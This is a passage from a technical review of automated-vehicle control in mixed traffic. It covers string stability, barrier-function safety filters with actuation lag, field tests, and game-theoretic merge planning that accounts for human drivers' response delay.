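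Their simulation provides little evidence about delays of human length, because it sets each driver's delay to $1/(2500\,\alpha)$ seconds, which is 0.01 s for the average driver ($\alpha = 0.04$). Drivers also differ in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each with a standard deviation of 10% of its average. The calculation introduces the delay and these differences at the same time, so it does not separate their effects. Because the delay is so short, the differences probably account for most of the drop.

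The paper's theory is more useful here. Li and colleagues simplify the string-stability condition and conclude that a driver cannot meet it if the delay is longer than $1/2(\alpha+\beta)$. With the example's values, that limit is 0.56 s. It is somewhat too cautious, because the full condition holds up to 0.68 s, but it is easy to calculate. Their design requires every driver behind the CAV to have a radio, and it assumes that the CAV receives their messages with no communication latency.

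Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, used a more realistic delay of 0.9 s, the value at which simulated drivers best matched 100 pairs of vehicles recorded on a Los Angeles motorway. The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model but misjudge distances, typically by about 5%, with each error lasting around 20 seconds. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 100 vehicles each to find out whether CAVs can cooperate when few other cars have radios.

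A CAV normally needs data from the car directly ahead to follow it cooperatively. The team also let CAVs use data from the second car ahead and estimate what the unconnected driver in between would do. When 10% of vehicles had radios, half of them CAVs, this raised the share of cooperative following from 9.5% to 18.2%. When CAVs could also change lanes to get behind a connected car, the share reached about 35% with radios in 6% of vehicles. The gains for traffic as a whole were modest, and comfort and fuel use improved noticeably only once 20% of vehicles had radios.

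In the simulation, a CAV also needed 4.5 s on average to identify the right car by matching the positions it received by radio with the cars its radar detected. CAVs wrongly treated about 6% of connected cars ahead as unconnected.

Every simulation used the same 0.9 s delay, so the study does not show how much the delay matters. It also cannot show much about collisions, because the simulated drivers brake at 8 m/s² without any delay when the time to collision falls below 3.6 s. A simulated driver closing at 5 m/s would start braking 18 m from the car ahead, whereas a real driver who still needed 0.9 s to react would first get 4.5 m closer. Mu and colleagues removed the delay in emergencies because long delays caused unrealistic crashes in the simulation.

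### When damping a wave causes a crash

The controller that best damps traffic waves may brake too gently to avoid hitting the car in front. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and Molnar, 2023) demonstrated this by simulating a line of four vehicles, with one human driver ahead of a CAV and two behind it. All four started at 20 m/s with gaps of 20 m. The CAV's controller met the condition for string stability from the front of the line to the back.

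The driver in front then braked at 6 m/s² for 3.3 s, almost to a standstill, and accelerated back to 20 m/s at the same rate. Over those 6.6 s, the front car travelled 65 m less than it would have at constant speed. The CAV began only 20 m behind, so it needed to shorten its own travel by more than 45 m in the same time to avoid a collision. Its controller slowed it much less than that, to pass a smaller disturbance to the drivers behind, and the CAV hit the front car. The last car in the line still slowed down less than the first, as the condition for string stability requires.

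A driver at the back can cause the same problem. In another simulation, the last human driver suddenly accelerated, the CAV's controller sped up in response, and the CAV hit the car in front.

### Control barrier functions

Yu and colleagues prevented both crashes with a control barrier function, which turns the requirement not to collide into a limit on acceleration at each moment. The designer first chooses a safe set, for example every situation in which the time gap is at least $T$. A function $B$ measures how far inside the set the car is. For a gap $s$ and speed $v$, it can be

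$$B = s - Tv$$

which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must then keep

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\gamma B$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin $B$ may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may do so. A car that starts inside the safe set and always obeys the constraint therefore never leaves it.

Suppose a CAV at 20 m/s is catching up with a car at 15 m/s, with $T = 0.5$ s and $\gamma = 1$ per second. Rearranging the constraint gives the highest acceleration the CAV may use.

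| Gap | Margin $B$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 14 m | 18 m/s² (no restriction in practice) |
| 14 m | 4 m | −2 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | −6 m/s² |

A safety filter applies this limit to the output of an ordinary controller. It passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command. The CAV can then use whichever controller damps waves best, and loses some damping only when it gets too close.

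Yu and colleagues also added constraints for the gaps between the drivers behind the CAV. These can conflict with the CAV's own constraint, for example when the CAV has to brake and a driver behind is too close. When they conflict, the filter prioritizes the CAV's gap. They argue that the CAV is mainly responsible for its own safety, that a crash involving the CAV would endanger the cars behind it anyway, and that real drivers may not behave as the model predicts.

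The guarantee depends on how hard the CAV can brake. When the researchers limited deceleration to 7 m/s² in the simulation with the braking front car, the CAV crashed again because it could not brake as hard as the filter required. A longer safety time prevented the crash, but when the last driver in the line accelerated, the longest safety time they tried left that driver less protected.

### Adapting the barrier to lag, latency and surprise

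A basic barrier function assumes that the car carries out each command at once. If the brakes respond 0.4 s later, the filter's limit on acceleration is based on a situation that has already changed. *Robust Safety for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Delays and Disturbances* (Zhao and Yu, 2023) therefore applies the constraint to a prediction of where the cars will be when the command takes effect. The prediction uses the current speeds and gaps and the commands that the CAV has sent but not yet carried out.

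The filter cannot know what the driver in front will do in the meantime. It assumes that the driver will hold their speed, then subtracts the largest error this could cause. If the driver can brake at up to $a$, the gap could turn out smaller than predicted by as much as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau_u^2$$

where $\tau_u$ is the actuation lag. With $a$ at 7 m/s², the allowance is 0.56 m for a lag of 0.4 s and 2.2 m for a lag of 0.8 s. Doubling the lag makes the allowance four times as large.

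Communication latency requires an extra margin that shrinks over time. The CAV in this design may receive data only from the last car in the line, 0.8 s late, and has to estimate the speeds and gaps of the cars in between. These estimates improve as more data arrives. The margin for actuation lag, however, is permanent because the driver in front can always brake without warning.

Zhao and Yu simulated a CAV with one human driver in front and four behind. The driver in front slowed from 20 m/s to 2.5 m/s at 5 m/s². With an ordinary wave-damping controller, the CAV steadied the line of cars but hit the one in front. A safety filter that ignored delay also failed to keep the cars safe. A filter adapted for delay prevented the collision, and it did better than the ordinary controller across actuation lags from 0.2 to 0.8 s.

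The human drivers in these simulations and in those by Yu and colleagues respond instantly, so the filters compensate for the CAV's delays but not for those of the drivers behind it. This matters most when a filter relies on those drivers. When the last driver in the line accelerated, Zhao and Yu's filter made the CAV speed up so that the drivers in between would follow it and make room. If those drivers took a second to respond, they would make room a second later.

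Chen and colleagues study connected cruise control, in which a CAV responds to the car directly ahead and to the speed of a car farther along, which it receives by radio. They give their human drivers a delay of 0.9 s. The CAV's acceleration approaches the commanded value gradually, reaching about 63% of it after one lag time. For the settings they tested, they found no controller strengths that were provably safe without a filter once this lag exceeded 0.3 s. Nearly all the provably safe settings were also string-stable, but many string-stable settings were not provably safe.

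The radio link helps when traffic slows, because the CAV can start braking when the distant car does, before the human driver directly ahead has responded, and the gap grows. When the distant car speeds up again, the link becomes a hazard, because the CAV accelerates while the driver ahead is still going slowly, and the gap shrinks. In the simulations, the safety filter intervened mostly during this acceleration. Linking to a car six places ahead made braking smoother than linking to one two places ahead, but the filter intervened for longer. With the filter, the CAV stayed in the safe set at lags of up to 1 s, although the guarantee assumes that the CAV can always brake as hard as the filter requires.

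### One controlled car on a ring road

In the best-known physical test of wave damping, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017, *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*) spaced 21 or 22 cars evenly around a 260 m single-lane circular track and told the drivers to behave as if in rush-hour traffic. In all three runs, a stop-and-go wave appeared within three minutes, although nothing obstructed the track. One of the cars, which a person steered throughout, then switched to a steadier speed.

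The controlled car was set to hold the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car in front sped away, then used that gap to keep rolling when the car in front slowed down. A separate rule took over at short distances. In the first run, if the controlled car was closing at 3 m/s, this rule began to reduce the car's speed at a gap of 15 m and required a complete stop at 7.5 m.

| Who controlled the speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Vehicles per hour |
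|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, with a target speed from the researchers | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained human driver, with a target speed from the researchers | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Computer, using the average of its own recent speed | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

The figures cover all the cars and compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control. In the first run, the wave weakened when the controlled car's target speed was 6.5 m/s and almost vanished at 7.5 m/s. It returned at 8 m/s, when the target was faster than the surrounding traffic, and also after the driver took back control of the speed.

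The run with the trained driver is the most informative about response delay. The driver presumably had an ordinary human delay but still halved the variation in speed by no longer chasing the car in front. This single run suggests that a driver can damp a wave by changing what they respond to, without responding faster.

The track also made damping easier than it would be on a motorway. It had only one lane, so nobody could move into the gap that the controlled car left. The wave passed through the controlled car repeatedly, whereas on an open road a car can only calm the traffic behind it. The researchers had told the other drivers to close any gaps, which stopped them from smoothing the wave themselves but may also have made the original wave worse. Traffic moved at about 27 km/h, and each run lasted at most ten minutes.

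### Tests on open roads

Over five days in November 2022, the American research project CIRCLES tested the idea by putting 100 specially equipped cars into motorway traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used a stretch of road with sensors that could track every vehicle.

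Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) suggested that one equipped car could influence up to 20 around it. CIRCLES says that smoothing traffic could save at least 10% of energy. Both figures are the researchers' expectations, not measurements from the motorway.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of one automated vehicle in one of the motorway's four lanes. They report that it reduced swings in speed over time and differences in speed between vehicles. This is better evidence about ordinary drivers than the ring road experiment, because these drivers had no instructions and could change lanes. But some of the smoothing might have happened anyway, since motorway traffic changes from minute to minute and nobody can rerun the same rush hour without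 the automated car. A result for one car also does not show what a fleet of 100 achieves.

Results for the whole fleet are harder to attribute to one controller because the equipment differed between makes of car. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), the journal version of the main paper, explains that the controller could command acceleration directly on some cars but could only change the settings of the built-in adaptive cruise control on others. Some controllers could use all of a car's sensor data and others only part of it. A real deployment would involve a similar mix of cars.

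Chen and colleagues cite experiments with real vehicles and human drivers in which connected cruise control outperformed ordinary adaptive cruise control, though they do not say by how much. They used speeds recorded in those experiments to test their safety filter in simulation, with an actuation lag of 0.6 s. The CAV stayed in the safe set only when the filter was on. The recorded drivers were all ahead of the simulated CAV, so the test does not show how a driver behind it would have coped.

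## Planning as a game between the automated vehicle and the human driver

The safety filters described above limit what a CAV may do when a gap gets small. Whether the CAV should try to enter the gap depends on whether the human driver will make room, which in turn depends on what the CAV does. Planners can use game theory to work out both decisions together.

### Why forecasting first can fail

In the planning cycle described in the first section, the forecast comes before the plan, so it cannot take account of the plan.

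Suppose the planner in the merge forecasts that the human driver will hold roughly 25 m/s, and slows the CAV to go behind. The driver now has no reason to make room and holds 25 m/s. The forecast was correct, but partly because the CAV acted on it. The driver might have slowed down if the CAV had kept accelerating, but the planner cannot detect this.

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) links this to the "frozen robot" problem, in which a robot in a crowd finds no path it considers safe and stops. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) gives the example of cars that get stuck at four-way stops.

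The opposite error is also possible. Drivers often brake for cars that push in, so a forecast based on such merges will predict braking. If the CAV then approaches hesitantly, the driver may not brake at all.

### The merge as a two-by-two game

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player, for example by weighing time, comfort and safety. In the merge, the players are the CAV, which can merge ahead or wait, and the human driver, who can yield or hold speed. The payoffs below are illustrative, and each pair lists the CAV's payoff first.

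| | Human yields | Human holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **CAV merges** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **CAV waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each player does best by going first but still gains something by yielding while the other goes. They lose time needlessly if both yield and crash if both go.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the driver yields, the CAV's best response is to merge (3 rather than 0). If the driver holds speed, its best response is to wait (1 rather than −10). The driver's best response is to yield if the CAV merges and to hold speed if it waits.

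Some games are easier because a player has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the other player does. In an example by Lin and Tian, a vehicle gets 2 or 5 for yielding, depending on the other vehicle's move, and 1 or 3 for accelerating against the same moves, so it should always yield. They say dominant strategies are rare in real traffic, and neither player in the merge has one.

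A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player gains by changing only its own. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a_i^*$ its equilibrium action and $a_{-i}^*$ the other player's, then for every player and every alternative action $a_i$:

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

The merge has two such equilibria in which neither player chooses at random: either the CAV merges and the driver yields, or the CAV waits and the driver holds speed.

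In the third equilibrium, which is mixed, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other player indifferent between their two actions. If the CAV merges with probability $p$, the driver expects a payoff of $p$ from yielding and $3 - 13p$ from holding speed. These are equal at $p = 3/14$. If the driver yields with probability $q$, the CAV expects $13q - 10$ from merging and $1 - q$ from waiting, which are equal at $q = 11/14$.

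In this equilibrium, both players press on about 4.6% of the time (3/14 × 3/14), and both hang back about 62% of the time. Each gets 0.21 on average, whereas in an orderly merge even the player who goes second gets 1.

No engineer would let a car choose at random like this, but the figure of 11/14 also means that merging makes sense for the CAV only if the driver is at least 79% likely to yield. If a crash counts as −100 instead of −10, this threshold rises to 97%, and at −1,000 it is 99.7%. A real crash is far worse than a few lost seconds, so a planner that estimates the driver's intention without trying to influence it will nearly always wait.

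### Who leads, and which equilibrium

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action first, and the other, the follower, then gives its best response. The leader need not be the car in front. It can work out the follower's response to each action and choose accordingly.

| Who commits first | What happens | Payoffs (CAV, human) |
|---|---|---|
| The CAV | It merges and the driver yields | 3, 1 |
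| The human driver | The driver holds speed and the CAV waits | 1, 3 |
| Each believes that they lead | Both press on | −10, −10 |
| Each believes that the other leads | Both hang back | 0, 0 |

Leading is worth two points more than following, so both players have a reason to claim the role.

Equilibrium selection is the choice between several equilibria. The payoffs alone do not determine that choice here. The common rule of picking the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff does not help, because both add up to 4. People rely on other cues, such as priority rules, who arrived first, an indicator light or a car that is already drifting towards the line. A rule that gives the main road priority favours the equilibrium in which the CAV waits. In dense traffic, however, drivers often let others in, and a CAV that always follows the rule may never merge.

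### From two choices to whole trajectories

A real planner chooses a sequence of accelerations and steering angles rather than one of two actions. Each player's payoff becomes a total reward $R$ over the next few seconds, which depends on the current situation $x$ and on both players' sequences, $u_A$ for the automated vehicle and $u_H$ for the human. If the automated vehicle leads, its planner has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

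$$u_A^* = \arg\max_{u_A} R_A\big(x, u_A, u_H^*(u_A)\big)$$

$$u_H^*(u_A) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_A, u_H)$$

For every plan it considers, the planner first finds the driver's best response (second line), and only then scores the plan (first line).

A simplified merge shows what this does. The CAV joins the lane $g$ metres ahead of the human driver at the same speed. The driver then brakes at $d$ m/s² for 4 s, which widens the gap by $8d$ metres. Both would like a gap of 40 m at the end, but braking is unpleasant for the driver and a bigger lead takes more acceleration from the CAV. Each wants to minimise a cost (a payoff with the sign reversed):

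$$J_H = (40 - g - 8d)^2 + 64d^2$$

$$J_A = (40 - g - 8d)^2 + 8g$$

Setting the derivative of $J_H$ to zero gives the driver's best response, $d = (40-g)/16$. The driver brakes at 1 m/s² when given a lead of 24 m and at 0.5 m/s² when given 32 m.

If the CAV leads, its planner substitutes this response into $J_A$ and finds that $J_A$ is lowest at a lead of 24 m. A planner can also look for a Nash equilibrium through iterated best response, updating each player's plan in turn while holding the other's fixed. If the planner starts by assuming that the driver does not brake, the CAV's best lead is 36 m. The driver responds by braking at 0.25 m/s², so the CAV's best lead falls to 34 m, then to 33 m, and settles at 32 m.

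| Planner's assumption | Lead when the CAV enters | Driver's braking | Gap after 4 s | Gap after 4 s if the driver does not react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CAV leads (Stackelberg) | 24 m | 1.0 m/s² | 32 m | 24 m |
| Neither leads (Nash) | 32 m | 0.5 m/s² | 36 m | 32 m |

The leading CAV cuts in closer because its planner assumes the driver will restore half of any distance it takes from the gap. This lowers the CAV's cost from 272 to 256 but raises the driver's from 32 to 128, and it leaves less room if the driver fails to react.

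Iterated best response does not always converge. In the two-by-two game, suppose the CAV starts by waiting and the driver by yielding, and both revise their choices simultaneously. The CAV switches to merging and the driver to holding speed, then both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever. If they take turns, the process converges immediately, but the CAV ends up merging if the starting guess is that the driver will yield, and waiting if the guess is that the driver will hold speed.

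Planners usually solve these games again in every planning cycle, which undermines the Stackelberg assumption that the leader commits to its action. A car that replans ten times a second can reverse its decision, and a driver who has learned that such cars give way may decide not to yield.

### Planning that influences people

The nested problem entered automated driving mainly through Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues' *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They modelled the human driver as planning optimally, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the driver's reward, or what the driver is trying to achieve, from recorded behaviour. The car merged behind the driver when the planner treated the driver as a moving obstacle, but merged ahead and relied on the driver to brake when the planner accounted for the driver's response.

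The planner also produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. It blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. A user study suggested that such manoeuvres affect how real people drive. However, the designers chose the car's rewards, and *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) notes that one of them explicitly favoured slowing the human down.

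According to the same paper, the method's main assumption is that the automated car plans first, and the driver knows that plan and treats it as fixed. This is reasonable over half a second, since a car cannot change course much in that time, but not over several seconds, because drivers see a car's movements and not its plans.

Fisac and colleagues therefore split the problem by time. For the next half-second, their planner uses a detailed model of the car and iterated best response. For the following 5 seconds, it uses a simpler model in which both players choose again every half-second. At each step, the automated car acts, the driver sees that action and responds, and neither needs to know the other's later plans.

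The planner solves this longer game backwards. It starts with the last half-second and calculates what each player would do in every possible situation, then uses the results to solve the step before, and so on back to the present. This produces a table of the long-term value of each situation, which the short-term planner uses to evaluate where its half-second plan would leave the car.

The planner was tested in simulation on a two-lane motorway, with an objective that favoured being ahead of the human driver. When the automated car started behind the human in the other lane, a version that planned only half a second ahead passed but did not merge. The full planner, which also used the long-term values, passed and merged. When both cars started in the same lane, the half-second version stayed behind the human. The full planner first drove up close to encourage the human to move over, and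 overtook in the other lane if that failed.

A longer horizon alone did not enable the short-term planner to overtake. Fisac and colleagues extended the horizon to 2 s, which made the planner too slow for real-time use. The human driver held 24 m/s, but at every step the planner predicted that the driver would accelerate out of the way, and the automated vehicle then had to brake abruptly.

When the short-term planner took into account how each adjustment to its plan would alter the driver's best response, as the Stackelberg planner does in the example above, the car tried to merge before passing the human, and crashed. Ignoring this effect made the car less aggressive and reduced the computation. These are single case studies with a simulated driver, so they show how the methods can fail but not how often.

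### The cost of computing a game

Nested problems take longer to solve because each candidate plan requires another optimisation. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) reports that planning with a model of a driver who responds optimally took about four times as long as planning with the simplest forecast. It proposes switching between models and using the slower one only when it is worth the extra time.

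The planner of Fisac and colleagues uses a table that has to cover every situation. A full description of two cars takes eight numbers, and a grid with 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion entries. Their simplified model needs only three or four numbers, which reduces the grid to about 74,000 or 227,000 entries. They still calculated the tables in advance, and they considered only two vehicles because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

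Other planners also limit the number of players. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), each automated car accounts for its influence on one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a graph of who affects whom to pick a few relevant road users. They report less unnecessary waiting at a simulated junction than with separate two-player games, and less computation than with a game that includes everyone.

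Two-player games are now limited more by their assumptions about the human driver than by computing speed. Some of the planners below run in a few hundredths of a second.

### Does the planner know the driver's payoffs?

If the planner has the driver's payoffs wrong, it will predict the wrong response. In the two-by-two game, a driver who is certain that the CAV will brake might assign a payoff of 2, instead of −10, to holding speed while the CAV merges. Holding speed is then the driver's best action whatever the CAV does, so a CAV that merges as the leader causes a crash.

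Modellers say they can learn payoffs from data. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for overtaking in *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints*. The CAV first chooses when to change lanes, and the overtaken driver responds by changing speed. The driver's payoff combines keeping the current speed, keeping a safe distance and avoiding hard braking. Yu and colleagues adjusted the weights of these terms by trial and error until the predicted responses matched the most common ones in highD, a set of recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles on German motorways.

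They avoided a nested search by replacing the driver's optimisation with the equations that any best response must satisfy, as $d = (40-g)/16$ replaced it in the example above. The resulting single problem took 0.058 s to solve on average, within the 0.1 s between planning cycles. A more detailed nonlinear method took 1.49 s.

The planner also allows for drivers who respond in less common ways. In the recordings, the acceleration of overtaken drivers varied most when the overtaking car was 0.5 s ahead of them. The planner uses this measured variation to keep the probability of breaking its distance rule below a set limit.

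Yu and colleagues simulated a polite driver who brakes, an aggressive one who speeds up and one who ignores the CAV. The CAV completed all three manoeuvres. The table gives the smallest time gap the CAV left after moving back in, using the planner, a simpler one that expects the other car to hold its speed, and the nonlinear method.

| Overtaken driver | Game-based planner | Constant-speed planner | Nonlinear planner |
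|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 2.42 s | 2.05 s | 1.47 s |
| Aggressive | 1.19 s | 1.65 s | 0.50 s |
| Does not respond | 1.98 s | 1.84 s | 0.93 s |

Against the aggressive driver, the simpler planner left the larger gap, although it spent 29 s in the overtaking lane instead of 21 s. A gap of 1.19 s is tight for a driver who needs 1.5 s to respond to a surprise. The test was fairly easy for all the planners because the CAV's speed limit was higher than the other car's, so it could overtake even when the driver accelerated. The simulated drivers also used the same form of payoff as the planner, with different weights.

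A payoff that fits the most common response may not fit a particular driver. A planner can instead estimate that driver's payoff during the encounter, and can act to learn more about it. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inches forward at a junction to see whether the other driver will yield. The later section on driving styles covers these methods.

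### Is the driver rational enough?

A best response requires the driver to compare the options correctly every time. Modellers usually relax this with a quantal response model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. If action $a$ has value $Q(a)$ to the driver, its probability is proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent driver. At $\beta = 0$, the driver chooses at random.

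In the two-by-two game with $\beta = 1$, the driver fails to yield to a merging CAV about once in 60,000 times, so the CAV should merge. With $\beta = 0.1$, the driver fails to yield a quarter of the time. Merging is then worth −0.25 on average to the CAV and waiting is worth 0.57, so the CAV should wait even though it leads. Fisac and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulation, where the automated car overtook when $\beta$ was 1 and stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3.

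Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues used this model with a real person in a driving simulator (*Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*). Four automated lorries drove in a line with a target gap of 9 m, and the nearest lorry played the game with the driver of a car beside them. The lorries opened a wider gap when the car urgently needed to move over to avoid an oncoming vehicle in its lane, and otherwise discouraged it from cutting in. A planner that looked only half a second ahead largely failed to distinguish these situations. Testing with a real person provides better evidence than using a simulated driver, but these were case studies, not a trial with many participants.

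The quantal response model does not describe distracted drivers well, which matters for safety. In the model, a mistake is less likely the worse its consequences would be for the driver. This is reasonable for a driver who is weighing the options, but a driver looking at a phone is not weighing them, and is no less likely to hold speed because a crash would be terrible. The measured spread that Yu and colleagues use does not depend on any assumption about why drivers depart from the prediction, so it can include some distracted drivers if the recordings contain enough of them. Neither approach models late responses, which the next section covers.

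### Do both agree on who leads?

Many Stackelberg planners assume that the automated vehicle leads. Yu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the planner controls only that vehicle. This explains why the assumption is convenient for the planner, but not why the human driver would follow.

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) treats the leader and follower roles as beliefs that can be wrong. In its model, a follower chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best, and a leader assumes that the other player will choose this way. Both players can be leaders at once, or both can be followers. The human driver infers the automated vehicle's role from how it moves and may switch to the opposite role. The planner looks for a trajectory that persuades the driver to become the follower.

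The simulation used a junction without traffic lights. The automated vehicle started 20 m from the conflict point at 4 m/s, and the human driver started from a similar position on the crossing road. Whichever vehicle reached the line first had priority. The table shows how often the automated vehicle got there first in 1,000 runs. Willingness to switch is the probability, at each update, that a driver with a reason to change roles does so.

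| Driver's actual willingness to switch | Planner's estimate | Driver starts as leader | Driver starts as follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Planner does not try to persuade | 0% | 97.9% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% | 38.9% |

Persuasion worked, but it almost disappeared when the planner slightly underestimated the driver's willingness to switch. He and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, which allows at most a 2% chance of the vehicles getting too close. When the planner estimates willingness at 0.95, it calculates a 5% chance that a driver who should switch will not. That exceeds the 2% limit, so the planner gives way.

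Overestimating the driver's willingness did little harm, and no run ended in a collision. These results do not justify assuming that everyone will give way, because the simulated driver follows the same model the planner uses, and even the least willing driver had a 30% chance of switching at each update. The simulation did not include a driver who never switches. The researchers list tests with people as future work.

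### Do both expect the same equilibrium?

Even when the payoffs are known and both players are rational, the merge has two equilibria, and problems arise when the players expect different ones. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025) addresses this with a planner that avoids committing to one equilibrium too early.

Their planner first solves a game like the two-by-two merge, but with more options. The automated vehicle chooses a gap and decides whether to stay in its lane, change lanes or drive near the lane marking to test the other driver's reaction. The driver behind the gap either asserts or yields. The planner simulates 5 s of traffic for each combination, adds up the costs and finds the equilibria. If there are several Nash equilibria, it chooses the one with the lowest combined cost. It also uses the driver's observed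 motion to update the probability that the driver is yielding.

The simulated drivers follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that can react to a car before it enters the lane. The model treats the merging car as if it were already in front, but farther away than it really is:

$$s_{\text{virtual}} = s\,\beta^{\,2|y|/w}$$

Here $s$ is the real distance along the road, $y$ the sideways distance to the centre of the driver's lane and $w$ the lane width. The parameter $\beta$, unrelated to the one above, is larger for drivers who are less willing to yield. With $\beta = 2$, a car 20 m ahead counts as 80 m ahead when it is in the next lane, 40 m when it is on the lane marking and 20 m once it is in the driver's lane. The driver therefore makes room gradually.

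A second stage turns the result into a branching trajectory. The first part of the trajectory has to work whether the driver asserts or yields, and the rest splits into one branch for each equilibrium, which may be Nash or Stackelberg. If the driver asserts, the vehicle already has a way back to its lane. The first stage takes about 10.5 ms and the second about 1 ms.

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in 100 on-ramp situations from INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic. In the first test, the other cars replayed their recorded movements whatever the automated vehicle did. The branching planner and a version that computed a Nash equilibrium without branches had no collisions. The other four planners had collisions, including one that assumed drivers would always yield and one that computed only a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the second test, the other cars reacted according to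 the Intelligent Driver Model. Collisions were much rarer, and the planners that relied on drivers yielding did well.

The two versions are biased in opposite directions. A replayed car cannot brake for the merging vehicle even if its driver would have, which penalises planners that expect cooperation. A car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model always makes room, which favours those planners. Real drivers fall somewhere in between. The planner without branches avoided collisions equally well, so the evidence for branching is modest. Branching gave larger safety margins in most situations and smoother steering, but slightly slower progress into the lane. Each situation lasted only 4 s, which is short for a contested merge.

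### When the human's response stops mattering

A CAV can sometimes avoid the game by cooperating with another CAV. *Cooperative Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic* (Li, Chavez Armijos and Cassandras, 2023) considers a CAV that wants to move into a faster lane, where a human driver is following another CAV. The first CAV can merge between the two, which requires predicting how the human will respond, or it can merge ahead of both while the other CAV adjusts its speed to make room. In the second case, the human only has to keep following the same car.

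For the first option, Li and colleagues use iterated best response among the three vehicles. This converged within five rounds in every case they simulated, but they have no general proof of convergence. For the second option, the two CAVs solve a joint problem that does not include the human's payoffs. The better option depends on the distance between the other CAV and the human driver when the manoeuvre starts. The costs below combine time, energy and changes of speed for all three vehicles.

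| Starting distance | Cost of merging between them | Cost of merging ahead of both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.37 | 3.99 |
| 30 m | 4.37 | 4.35 |
| 40 m | 4.37 | 4.69 |
| 100 m | 4.37 | 6.46 |

In this example, merging ahead of both is the better option up to a starting distance somewhere between 30 and 40 m. It takes longer (5.3 s instead of 3.4 s when starting from 20 m), but the CAV avoids a narrow gap in front of a driver whose reaction it would have to predict.

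The human's choice no longer affects the plan, but their ability to brake still matters because the cooperating CAV may slow down in front of them. Li and colleagues mention 1.8 s as the usual reaction time in the safe-distance formula, but their simulation uses 0.6 s. For a driver at 24 m/s, the shorter time reduces the required distance between the centres of the two cars from 44.7 m to 15.9 m. With the usual value, starting distances of 20, 30 and 40 m would be unsafe, so the threshold in the table depends on a very short reaction time.

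The method also needs a CAV directly ahead of the human driver. If CAVs make up 5% of traffic and are spread randomly through it, only about one human driver in twenty is directly behind one.

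## Adding response delay to the game

In the games in the previous section, the driver responds instantly. A planner that solves such a game ten times a second therefore models a driver who can notice a change, decide and brake again every 0.1 s, although real drivers often need 1 s or more to do this.

### A gap that is too short

Suppose the CAV enters the lane at 20 m/s and holds that speed, in front of a driver travelling at 25 m/s. The driver starts to brake after a delay of $\tau$ seconds, at $b$ = 2.5 m/s². Until then, the gap shrinks by 5 m every second. After that, the driver needs 2 s to lose the excess speed $\Delta v$ of 5 m/s, and the gap shrinks by another 5 m. To avoid contact, the gap at the start must be at least

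$$s_{\min} = \Delta v\,\tau + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2b} = 5\tau + 5 \text{ metres}$$

This is 5 m with no delay, 10 m with a delay of 1 s and 12.5 m with a delay of 1.5 s.

A planner that assumes an instant response will accept a gap of 7 m and predict that 2 m will remain. If the driver takes 1 s to respond, they hit the CAV about 1.5 s after it enters, while still travelling 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) faster than it. A 7 m gap is long enough only if the delay is 0.4 s or less.

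Replanning corrects the mistake too slowly, because in every cycle the planner expects the driver to start braking at that moment.

| Time since the CAV entered | Actual gap | Smallest gap the planner now expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7 m | 2 m |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | 1 m |
| 0.4 s | 5 m | 0 m |
| 1.0 s | 2 m | None (collision) |

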